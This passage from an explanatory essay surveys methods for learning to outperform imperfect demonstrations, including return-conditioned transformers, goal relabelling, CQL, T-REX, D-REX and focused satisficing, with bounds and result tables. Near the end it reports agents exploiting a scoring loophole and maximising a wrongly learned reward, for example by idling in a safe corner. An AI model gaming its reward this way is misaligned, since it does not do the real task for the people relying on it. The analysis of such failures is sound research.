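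The same paper has a bound for a model trained on limited data. Let $\hat\pi_f$ be the policy it learns and $\pi_f$ the policy it would learn from unlimited data. Then

$$J(\pi_f) - J(\hat\pi_f) \le \frac{C}{\alpha} H^2 \sqrt{2L}$$

where *L* is the model's excess prediction error and *C* is the largest factor by which $\pi_f$ visits any situation more often than the record does. In this bound, α is the smallest probability of the requested return in any situation, and not only at the start. A return that is ten times rarer makes the bound ten times weaker. The guaranteed gap shrinks with the fourth root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. For plain imitation of an inconsistent player, it takes four times as much. Brandfonbrener and colleagues do not know whether the fourth root is unavoidable.

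They also produced the failure in a simulation where a point moves across a plane towards a goal in the centre. The training data were random walks that drifted to the top right. Models with return labels did well when the reward increased gradually towards the goal, but struggled when only reaching the goal earned a reward. When a ring of penalties surrounded the goal, they couldn't achieve a positive return, because few, if any, of the walks in the training data had one.

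Wins in chess are common enough to avoid this problem, since one of the two amateurs usually wins however badly both play. Games without a blunder are much rarer. If 11% of a player's moves are blunders, as in the KTH students' data, and blunders occur independently, the player makes none in only about one 38-move game in 84.

### A new request at every step

*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary return labels but changes the requested return. Decision Transformer's requests must be consistent, so it can only target total returns that some complete episode achieved. The new method drops this requirement and, in every situation, requests the highest remaining return that any demonstrator in the data obtained from there.

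Suppose two recorded episodes pass through the same midpoint. The first earned 10 points before it and 2 after, and the second earned 4 before and 7 after. With the usual method, the highest available target is 12, and the learner gets 12. The new method also starts with a target of 12 and copies the first episode up to the midpoint, but it then sets a target of 7 instead of 2 for the rest and finishes with 17.

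This doesn't always find the best combination. If the second episode had earned 9 points after the midpoint, its total of 13 would have been the highest in the record. The learner would have copied its opening and finished with 13, although 19 was possible. Liu and colleagues prove that an extended version that looks several steps ahead can find the best policy that the record supports.

For the basic version, they prove that the new requests do at least as well as any consistent request. We should rely on this only where chance plays little part, because the highest return from a situation may have been luck. In the earlier example, the request would be 1, and the learner would choose the gamble over the safe 0.99. In the two-room example, the highest total in a record of 10,000 episodes would be about 4 in the good room and about 6 in the poor one, so the first request would still lead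 to the poor room.

### Relabelling failures as successes

Some learners have many possible goals. If a robot aims a ball at the left bin and hits the one on the right, it has still produced an example of how to hit the bin on the right. A popular method relabels each episode with the goal it reached and trains a model to imitate the actions for each goal. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that this method can make a policy worse, even though it seems to waste no data.

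Suppose aiming left hits the left bin 60% of the time and the right bin 40%, and aiming right does the reverse. When asked for the left bin, the robot aims left 90% of the time, so it succeeds 58% of the time. When asked for the right bin, it aims right equally often and has the same success rate. If it practises both goals equally often, it aims left on half its throws. Among the throws that hit the left bin, 60% were aimed left. A model that imitates those throws when asked for the left bin will therefore aim left only 60% of the time, and its success rate will fall to 52%.

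Eysenbach and colleagues explain this by splitting the method into two steps. Relabelling first averages the robot's policies for all its goals, which here gives a success rate of 50%. It then favours the actions that reached the requested goal, which raises the rate to 52%. The second step always improves on the average, in agreement with Russo, but may not recover what the first step lost. In their own example the final policies are 13% worse than the initial ones, and they prove that repeating the process can make a policy worse every time.

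Averaging does no harm if different goals lead the robot into different situations, and it can help if the goals require similar actions. It hurts when the same situation requires different actions for different goals. A learner with only one goal can avoid this problem by collecting all its new experience while pursuing that goal.

For several goals, their repair removes the effect of the averaging. It trains a second model to imitate all the actions without any goal label, and then combines the two models with the old policy:

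$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s, g) \propto \frac{\pi_{\text{relabelled}}(a \mid s, g)}{\pi_{\text{all}}(a \mid s)}\; \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s, g)$$

For the left bin, aiming left gets a weight of 0.6/0.5 × 0.9 = 1.08 and aiming right gets 0.4/0.5 × 0.1 = 0.08. The new policy aims left 93% of the time and succeeds 58.6% of the time, slightly more often than the old one. To prove that repeated rounds approach the best policy, Eysenbach and colleagues also have to discard episodes that the policy for the relabelled goal would have been much more or less likely to produce. They found this filtering unnecessary in practice.

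On standard tests, the repair improved the median result by only 3%. The improvement was 149% when the data was changed to make some actions much more common than others, and 62% when it was changed to make some goals much more common than others. The standard tests may therefore have been easy for relabelling because their data was so evenly balanced.

### How the methods compare on poor data

*When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues, 2023) compared Decision Transformer with plain imitation and CQL. Some of its tests used the same three walking robots and scoring scale as the original Decision Transformer tests. The others used a simulated robot arm and measured success rates in per cent.

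| Source of the record | Plain imitation | Decision Transformer | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots, reward at every step | 38.7 | 77.5 | 83.6 |
| Walking robots, all reward at the end | 38.7 | 76.6 | 40.8 |
| Robot arm, programs still in training | 57.2 | 88.2 | 30.0 |
| Robot arm, one skilled person | 91.3 | 83.1 | 45.6 |
| Robot arm, the least skilled people | 59.5 | 52.4 | 5.8 |

The data in the first two rows differ only in the timing of the rewards. CQL lost half its score when all the reward came at the end, probably because it has to pass information back from the last step to the first, one step at a time. Decision Transformer is given the return at every step and was almost unaffected.

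Surprisingly, plain imitation had the highest success rate on all eight records of human demonstrations, including the one from the least skilled people. Bhargava and colleagues suspect that these records were good enough for plain imitation and too small for a transformer. When they added an equal amount of random behaviour to several of the records, plain imitation usually lost the most performance, while the other two methods lost less than 10% on average.

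These results don't show whether a learner trained on return labels mistakes luck for skill, because the data came from deterministic environments. Bhargava and colleagues added noise to the robots' actions only after training. CQL was the most robust method when the noise was strong and the data were poor.

In the table, plain imitation learns from every episode. When Bhargava and colleagues gave it only the better episodes of the walking robots, it scored highest with the top 20 to 40%. In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) compared this filtering with Decision Transformer on the tasks where all the reward comes at the end. On the walking robots, imitating the best tenth of the episodes scored 78.2, against 75.4 for Decision Transformer, and did better on seven of the nine records. On the robot arm, imitating only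 the successful episodes gave a success rate of 89%, compared with 86% for Decision Transformer. Filtered imitation also used a network half the size and took about a third of the training time.

These differences are small, but they suggest that a return label adds little to filtering when the only reward comes at the end. Omori and colleagues also trained Decision Transformer on only the best tenth of the walking episodes, and its score fell to 72.9. When trained on all the episodes, it had evidently learned something from the other nine-tenths, but not enough to beat a simpler network trained without them.

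## What it takes to guarantee more than the best demonstrator

Filtering and return labels both depend on episodes that went well from start to finish. Suppose a game has two decisions, each worth one point, and the first doesn't affect the situation the player faces at the second. Player A always gets the first decision right and the second wrong, and player B does the reverse, so every recorded episode scores 1.

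Nobody ever scored 2, so a model with return labels has no examples to follow if we ask for 2. If we ask for 1, it copies one player or the other and scores 1. In the basic method of Liu and colleagues, we ask for the highest remaining return in every situation. The model then gets the second decision right by copying B. But at the first decision, both players' episodes have the same return, so it picks A's action only half the time and averages 1.5.

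*Dynamic programming* gives each action its own value. It starts at the last decision and works backwards, adding the reward for an action to the value of the best action in the situation that follows:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

At the second decision, B's action is worth 1 and A's is worth 0. At the first, A's action is worth 1 + 1 = 2 and B's is worth 0 + 1 = 1. A learner that always takes the highest-value action scores 2 by combining A's first action with B's second, which researchers call *stitching*.

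In chess, player A might have an opening that always leads to a winning rook endgame, which A then loses. Player B's opening usually loses outright but occasionally reaches the same endgame, which B wins. Every recorded win starts with B's opening, so a model that copies the winners will play it. Dynamic programming values the endgame as a win because B won it, so it selects A's opening, which always reaches that endgame.

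Stitching only works if the two players reach the same situation, or situations the learner can recognise as equivalent. It also requires knowing which decisions earned the reward. If the record of the two-decision game gave only each episode's total reward, we couldn't tell which of A's decisions had earned the point.

### What recorded rewards can guarantee

With limited data, the values are estimates, and always choosing the highest one favours actions that succeeded by luck. If someone tried a strange move once and won, its estimated value is 1, while a sound move that won 600 games out of 1,000 gets 0.6. *Conservative* methods therefore subtract a penalty that is larger for actions with less data. With a penalty of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for an action that appears *n* times, the strange move falls to 0 and the sound move only to 0.57.

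*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compares plain imitation with a method of this kind. Its bounds depend on how well the record covers optimal play. Let $d^*(s,a)$ be the share of an optimal player's decisions that consist of taking action *a* in situation *s*, and let $d_{\text{rec}}(s,a)$ be the same share in the record. Coverage is measured by $C^*$, the largest value of $d^*/d_{\text{rec}}$, which equals 1 for a record of optimal play. In the two-decision game, each right decision makes up half of an optimal player's decisions but only a quarter of the record, so $C^*$ is 2. If the record lacks an action that optimal play requires, $C^*$ is infinite.

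Suppose that no episode can return more than 1, that episodes last about *H* steps, and that the record has *N* decisions covering |*S*| situations. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected shortfall from optimal play is at most

$$\text{plain imitation:}\quad \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{|S|H}{N}$$

$$\text{conservative offline RL:}\quad \sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|S|H}{N}$$

More data shrinks only the second term for imitation, but it shrinks both terms for offline reinforcement learning. Since the comparison is with optimal play, an offline reinforcement learner with enough data will exceed every suboptimal demonstrator, as long as $C^*$ is finite. Even if the demonstrators choose the right action only one time in ten, $C^*$ is around 10 and the learner needs about ten times as much data as it would from optimal play. But the guarantee fails if no demonstrator ever plays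 some necessary move.

Both formulas are upper bounds, so comparing them doesn't prove that imitation does worse. The first term for imitation is often too large to be informative. With $C^*$ = 2 and 40 steps it is 20, although no policy can fall short by more than 1. Imitation probably still has a permanent error, because a perfect copy of the record plays like the pooled demonstrators, who are not optimal. The analysis also treats every situation separately, which would make |*S*| enormous in chess. Kumar and colleagues leave the extension to networks that generalise for future work.

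Recorded rewards don't help much when the demonstrator is already perfect. In that case, no method has a better worst case than |*S*|*H*/*N*, which plain imitation achieves up to logarithmic factors. Plain imitation errs only in situations missing from the record, and the record has no rewards for those situations either.

Rewards become useful if the learner starts from different situations than the demonstrator did, or if only a few decisions matter much. A robot crossing a wide room can take almost any path, but it must go through the doorway precisely. Plain imitation uses data to copy the demonstrator's exact path across the room, while a learner that sees rewards can learn that many paths are good enough. Kumar and colleagues prove an advantage for one offline method when about one decision per episode is critical, under the simplifying assumption that the record covers every action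 in every situation.

Mistakes in the record can even help. The careful driver from an earlier section never showed how to get back from the edge of the road, but a sloppy driver would. If a noisy record covers the situations that optimal play visits often, the bound for offline reinforcement learning grows with the square root of the episode length, while the bound for plain imitation of the same amount of expert play grows in proportion to the length.

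Some methods estimate each action's value by assuming that the player will continue as the demonstrators did, and then improve the policy only once. This is enough for the two-decision game, where A's first action is worth 1.5 by this measure and B's is worth 0.5. It fails in the two-room task from the previous section. The demonstrators make so many mistakes in the good room that entering it is worth only about 0.11 points, compared with 0.5 for the poor room. After one round of improvement, the learner plays perfectly in either room but still enters the poor one. A second round bases its estimates on this better play, so the learner enters the good room and doubles its score.

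### Where offline reinforcement learning wins and loses

Kumar and colleagues tested these predictions with CQL, the conservative method from the previous section. On three simulated tasks in which a robot arm had to open a drawer or move objects before grasping something, they compared expert data with an equal amount of noisy data that included failed attempts. The table gives success rates.

| Task | Plain imitation, expert data | CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
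|---|---|---|---|
| Open and grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

CQL's gains over imitation on noisy data are very large, and they are larger on the 80-step task in the last row than on the 40-step task in the first. But the table doesn't include the success rate of the program that supplied the demonstrations, so we can't tell whether CQL exceeded it.

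CQL also needed careful tuning. Without it, CQL did worse than plain imitation in nine of eleven tests on expert data, including two of the three robot tasks above. With tuning, it did better in eight, though a few of those leads were within the margin of error. The tuning didn't require any extra test runs, whereas plain imitation's score came from its best version at any point in training.

Plain imitation still did best on two of the tests. After learning from human demonstrations, it opened a door with a simulated hand 86.3% of the time, compared with 79.1% for CQL. In a large maze, it succeeded 4.8% of the time and CQL never did. Plain imitation also did best on all eight human records in Bhargava and colleagues' experiments. Together, these results suggest trying imitation first when the demonstrations are good and the record is small.

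If the demonstrations don't include the good actions, the learner has to find them by trying actions and observing the rewards. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) combines this trial and error with demonstrations that record only the situations a demonstrator went through. The learner infers the unrecorded actions from its own experience. It follows the demonstrator while that seems useful and relies on its own estimates once it appears able to do better. Its returns were up to 130% higher than those of a standard reinforcement learning method without demonstrations. The demonstrations speed up learning here, but the learner can exceed them because it also learns from rewards.

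### What one ranking guarantees

Many records contain no rewards. When a person shows a robot how to fold a shirt, nobody scores the attempts, but an observer can often tell which of two was better. Without reward information, a learner is certain to do no worse than the demonstrator only if it matches the demonstrator's occupancy. We can calculate how much a single comparison adds.

Suppose we know only that A scores at least as well as B on average. In terms of their occupancies, the true reward *r* must satisfy

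$$\sum_{s,a} \big(\mu_A(s,a) - \mu_B(s,a)\big)\, r(s,a) \ge 0$$

We want a policy π that is no worse than A under every reward that satisfies this inequality. One way to get it is to start at B's occupancy, move in a straight line to A's, and keep going:

$$\mu_\pi = \mu_A + \lambda(\mu_A - \mu_B), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

Multiplying by the reward and adding up gives

$$J(\pi) = J(A) + \lambda\big(J(A) - J(B)\big)$$

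so the learner gains λ times A's lead over B.

No other policy is certain to be as good as A. We can write $\mu_\pi - \mu_A = \lambda(\mu_A - \mu_B) + w$, where $w$ is orthogonal to $\mu_A - \mu_B$. If $w$ is not zero, the reward $-w$ gives A and B equal scores, which is consistent with the ranking, but scores π lower than A by $\|w\|^2$. If $w$ is zero but $\lambda$ is negative, the reward $\mu_A - \mu_B$ scores A above B and π below A.

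For example, suppose A blunders in 10% of cases and B in 30%. Moving from B to A reduces the rate by 20 percentage points, and continuing half that distance in the same direction reduces it by another 10, to zero. If a good move earns 1 and a blunder earns 0, A averages 0.9, B averages 0.7 and the new policy averages 1. We only needed to know that A was better and that the two players blundered at different rates, not which moves were blunders.

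The line can't continue forever, because no policy can take an action a negative number of times. If *m* is the smallest value of $\mu_A/\mu_B$ for anything B does, the largest possible step is

$$\lambda = \frac{m}{1-m}$$

In the example, *m* is 1/3 and λ is 1/2. Now suppose there are two kinds of blunder. A makes a bad capture 8% of the time and a bad retreat 2% of the time, while B's figures are 20% and 10%. The smallest ratio falls to 0.2, so λ falls to 0.25. The step eliminates bad retreats but reduces bad captures only to 5%.

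If B does anything that A never does, *m* is zero and the learner can only copy A. This almost always happens in chess, because a weak player's games contain plenty of positions and moves that never appear in a stronger player's. A comparison between two real players therefore guarantees essentially nothing if the reward could be anything.

We can get more from a ranking if we assume that the reward depends on only a few features. Suppose a walking robot's reward is a weighted sum of its speed and energy use, with unknown weights. Demonstrator A walks at 1.0 metres per second and uses 50 units of energy, and is ranked above B, which walks at 0.8 and uses 60. A policy that walks at 1.2 and uses 40 improves on A by the same amounts that A improves on B, so it is at least as good as A, even if it moves its legs in a way neither demonstrator did. The learner has to extrapolate only speed and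 energy use, rather than what happens in every situation and action.

More comparisons add more directions, which the learner can safely combine. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) examine how comparisons narrow down the possible rewards. Each comparison rules out the feature weights on one side of a plane through the origin. If the comparisons are random, each one removes about half of the remaining wrong weights, so seven remove about 99% of them. They acknowledge that we can't sample random comparisons in practice. Real ones often overlap. If A beats B and B beats C, comparing A with C adds nothing.

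### T-REX learns a reward from rankings

The features usually aren't known either. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX that learns them with a neural network. The network gives each situation a reward $\hat r(s)$. The total reward of an episode then determines the probability that it is better than another:

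$$P(\tau_j \text{ better than } \tau_i) = \frac{\exp \sum_{s \in \tau_j} \hat r(s)}{\exp \sum_{s \in \tau_i} \hat r(s) + \exp \sum_{s \in \tau_j} \hat r(s)}$$

If the totals are 3 and 1, for instance, the network predicts with 88% confidence that the first episode is better. Training adjusts the rewards to make the known rankings as probable as possible. A reinforcement learning program then practises the task, trying to maximise the learned reward without access to the true one.

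T-REX can work with very few demonstrations. In the video game tests, Brown and colleagues used 12 episodes per game, taken from successive stages of a program's training. For most games, they cut these episodes into short clips and compared 6,000 pairs, assuming that a clip from a better episode is itself better. This isn't always true, but the errors tend to average out. They also covered the on-screen score so that the network couldn't use it.

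Unlike ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, T-REX doesn't assume the demonstrations are optimal. It only requires the learned reward to increase from worse demonstrations to better ones, and that reward can be higher still for behaviour nobody demonstrated. Whether that behaviour is better depends on whether the learned reward still increases with true performance beyond the demonstrations.

The rankings don't have to be perfect. On a simulated hopping robot, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the comparisons. Ranking the episodes by when the program produced them, on the assumption that later ones were better, worked about as well as true rankings on most robot tests. When online workers ranked the video game episodes, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. On the racing game Enduro, where the workers were right only 58.6% of the time, its score fell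 from 587 to almost zero.

### D-REX makes its own rankings

D-REX, the second method from Brown's group, needs no human rankings. It trains a model by plain imitation, runs it with different amounts of random noise, and ranks the resulting play on the assumption that more noise makes play worse. It then gives this ranking to T-REX. That assumption is itself information about rewards, so D-REX is not an exception to the rule that no learner can guarantee an improvement without such information.

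The ranking derivation shows what this assumption can guarantee. In an earlier example, a demonstrator with 30 legal moves played the best one 13% of the time and each of the others 3%. Random play would choose each move 3.3% of the time. If we know that random play is worse, we can draw a line from its move probabilities to the demonstrator's and extend it further in the same direction. Extending it by nine times the distance between the two brings the other moves to zero and the best move to 100%. Voting gives the same result when slips are uniform.

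Real players never make some moves, but random play includes them, so the strict step has length zero. D-REX's results therefore depend on how its network generalises. The noise assumption can also be wrong in particular positions. If the copied players always fall for the same trap, a random move there is often an improvement, and the automatic ranking is backwards.

Brown and colleagues do prove a condition under which a learner exceeds the average of its demonstrations:

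$$J(\pi^*) - J(\text{demonstrations}) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\epsilon_r}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is how far the demonstrations fall short of optimal play on average. On the right, $\epsilon_r$ is the largest error in the learned reward in any situation, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference between the learner and an optimal player in any feature total. The theorem assumes that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features and that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most one.

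Poor demonstrations make the condition easier to meet because they leave more room for improvement. With γ = 0.99, the condition multiplies the reward error by 200. If the demonstrations fall 40 points short of optimal, the learned reward has to be accurate to within 0.2 in every state, even if $\epsilon_\Phi$ is zero. If they fall 5 points short, it has to be accurate to within 0.025.

The same proof gives a guarantee against the best demonstration if we put its return on the left side, but then the gap is smaller. Either way, we can't check the condition without knowing the true reward. The condition also requires the learner's features to be close to those of optimal play, which is much of what we wanted to prove.

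### Scores against the best demonstration

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
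| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games. D-REX did so in six of seven games and on two simulated robots. Beating the single best episode is harder than beating the best demonstrator's average. However, both papers report the best of three training runs as judged by the true score, and a user without access to that score couldn't tell which run was best. The demonstrations were also very weak, which left a lot of room for improvement.

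The very high scores on Q\*bert are partly luck. T-REX's learned reward predicted the true score poorly in this game, but its agent learned to earn points repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations showed. D-REX exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

A learned reward might also be just a bonus for staying alive. Brown and colleagues tested this by training another program with a reward of 1 for every step. D-REX did better than that program in every game except Pong.

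Trained on demonstrations by human beginners, T-REX beat the best demonstration in three of five games. On Video Pinball, it scored 20,000, compared with 4,210 for the best demonstration. It failed on Ms Pacman and Montezuma's Revenge, which, like Hero, require navigating a maze and balancing several objectives.

### Doing better on every feature

Syed and Schapire's guarantee applies to the walking example if we know that speed is good and energy use is bad. Any policy that is faster than A and uses less energy is then at least as good as A, whether or not it lies on the line from B through A. One such policy would walk at 1.05 metres per second and use 30 units of energy.

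This set of safe policies is much larger than one ranking allows, and the learner doesn't need a second demonstrator. The guarantee compares the learner with the demonstrator's average, so a learner with several demonstrators would have to copy only the best one to be sure of matching that person. Syed and Schapire demonstrated the method on a toy video game. Brown and colleagues point out that the method needs someone to design the features and know their directions, and that it has to solve the whole task repeatedly.

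*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to individual demonstrations. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for something acceptable instead of the best. The paper assumes that a demonstrator had an unknown standard and was satisfied with the result. If the learner does at least as well as the demonstration on every feature, it should satisfy that standard too.

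For each feature *k*, they measure a cost *f*, such as distance from the landing pad, and penalise the learner by

$$\max\big(0,\ \alpha_k(f_k^{\text{learner}} - f_k^{\text{demo}}) + 1\big)$$

The penalty is zero only if the learner's cost is below the demonstrated cost by a safety margin of at least 1/α. With α = 1 and a demonstrated cost of 5, a learner with a cost of 4.5 has a penalty of 0.5, and one with a cost of 3.5 has none. If all the penalties against a demonstration are zero, the learner beats it under any non-negative weights.

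Poor demonstrations are easy to beat on every feature, so they soon stop affecting the learner, and training concentrates on the good ones. Under certain conditions, the share of demonstrations that no longer affect the learner predicts how it will do on new ones. If 30 of 100 demonstrations still carry a penalty on some feature, the learner should be acceptable for at least 70% of new demonstrations on average. This does not guarantee that it will beat the best demonstrations.

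The table compares the main version of the paper's method with T-REX. The demonstrations in the first five rows came from an imperfect program, and those in the last row came from non-experts.

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Focused satisficing | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 76 | 194 | 198 | 199 |
| Lunar lander | 112 | 284 | 268 | −171 |
| Hopping robot | 939 | 3,441 | 1,470 | 1,335 |
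| Running robot | 680 | 1,483 | 1,591 | 1,017 |
| Walking robot | 968 | 4,293 | 1,688 | 20 |
| Lunar lander, human players | 173 | 303 | 193 | −569 |

Focused satisficing beat the average demonstration in every row but beat the best one in only two. In the first five rows there was a single demonstrator, an erratic program whose best episode out of 100 was unusually lucky. Its average score is the measure of its strength, so the learner did exceed its demonstrator in the strict sense. We can't draw the same conclusion for the human players, because the best of them may average more than 193.

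Performance depends heavily on the features. When Shah and colleagues gave T-REX their hand-designed features, its score on the lunar lander rose from −171 to 195. When their own method learned its features from preferences, its score improved to 2,592 on the walking robot but fell to −269 on the lunar lander.

### Rewarding novelty

A learner can also explore beyond its demonstrations without any ranking. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* adds two exploration rewards to imitation. It trains a model to predict what happens next in the demonstrations, and rewards the learner for reaching situations where the model's predictions are wrong. It also rewards the learner for reaching situations unlike those it has visited recently.

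The demonstrations covered only a tenth of what an expert program did before losing its first life. Over six video games, the learner averaged 5.33 times the expert's score, compared with 0.37 times for imitation alone. With the two exploration bonuses but no imitation reward, the learner still achieved 4.71 times the expert's score, so most of the gain came from seeking novelty rather than copying the expert.

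This works because, in many video games, a player who survives longer and clears more levels sees more new things and also scores more points. The gains were smaller on simulated robots, and the paper lists as a limitation that the task has to reward seeking novelty. The method would suit chess poorly, since the easiest way to reach unfamiliar positions is to play strange moves. The paper proves that a theoretical version of the method approaches the best policy for its combined objective, but that objective includes novelty, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a higher game score.

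### When the learned reward is wrong

A learner that maximises the wrong reward can perform far worse than its demonstrators. Suppose three recorded games lasted 100, 200 and 300 steps and scored 1, 2 and 3 points. A learned reward of 1 per step would rank these games correctly. But a learner that maximises it might find a safe corner and stay there for 10,000 steps without scoring. It would receive over 30 times the learned reward of the best demonstration while scoring fewer points than the worst.

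Ranking the demonstrations more accurately wouldn't reveal this error, because the learned reward already ranks them correctly. The error appears only in situations that no demonstration reached, and training steers the learner toward those situations if the reward there is too high.

In Pong, T-REX's learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner. In Hero, T-REX scored zero, although its best demonstration scored 13,235. On a simulated four-legged robot, the best demonstration travelled 54.6 units and T-REX only 7.3, because the learned reward was only loosely related to the true one. A learned reward can also leave out something the demonstrators cared about. In Shah and colleagues' pole-balancing test, T-REX kept the pole up almost perfectly but moved the cart around much more than the demonstrators did.

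*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that matching the demonstrator's feature totals avoids this danger. But the learner has to move away from the demonstrator to improve, and the protection weakens as it does.

Another way to catch errors is to compare the learner's own episodes during training. Brown and colleagues compared T-REX with an earlier method that does this, using about 3,400 comparisons per game to T-REX's maximum of 66. The earlier method scored 35,000 on Hero and 19 on Pong, while T-REX scored 0 and −2. But the earlier method also started from much better demonstrations, so the extra comparisons may not explain the whole difference. It beat its best demonstration in only three of nine games.
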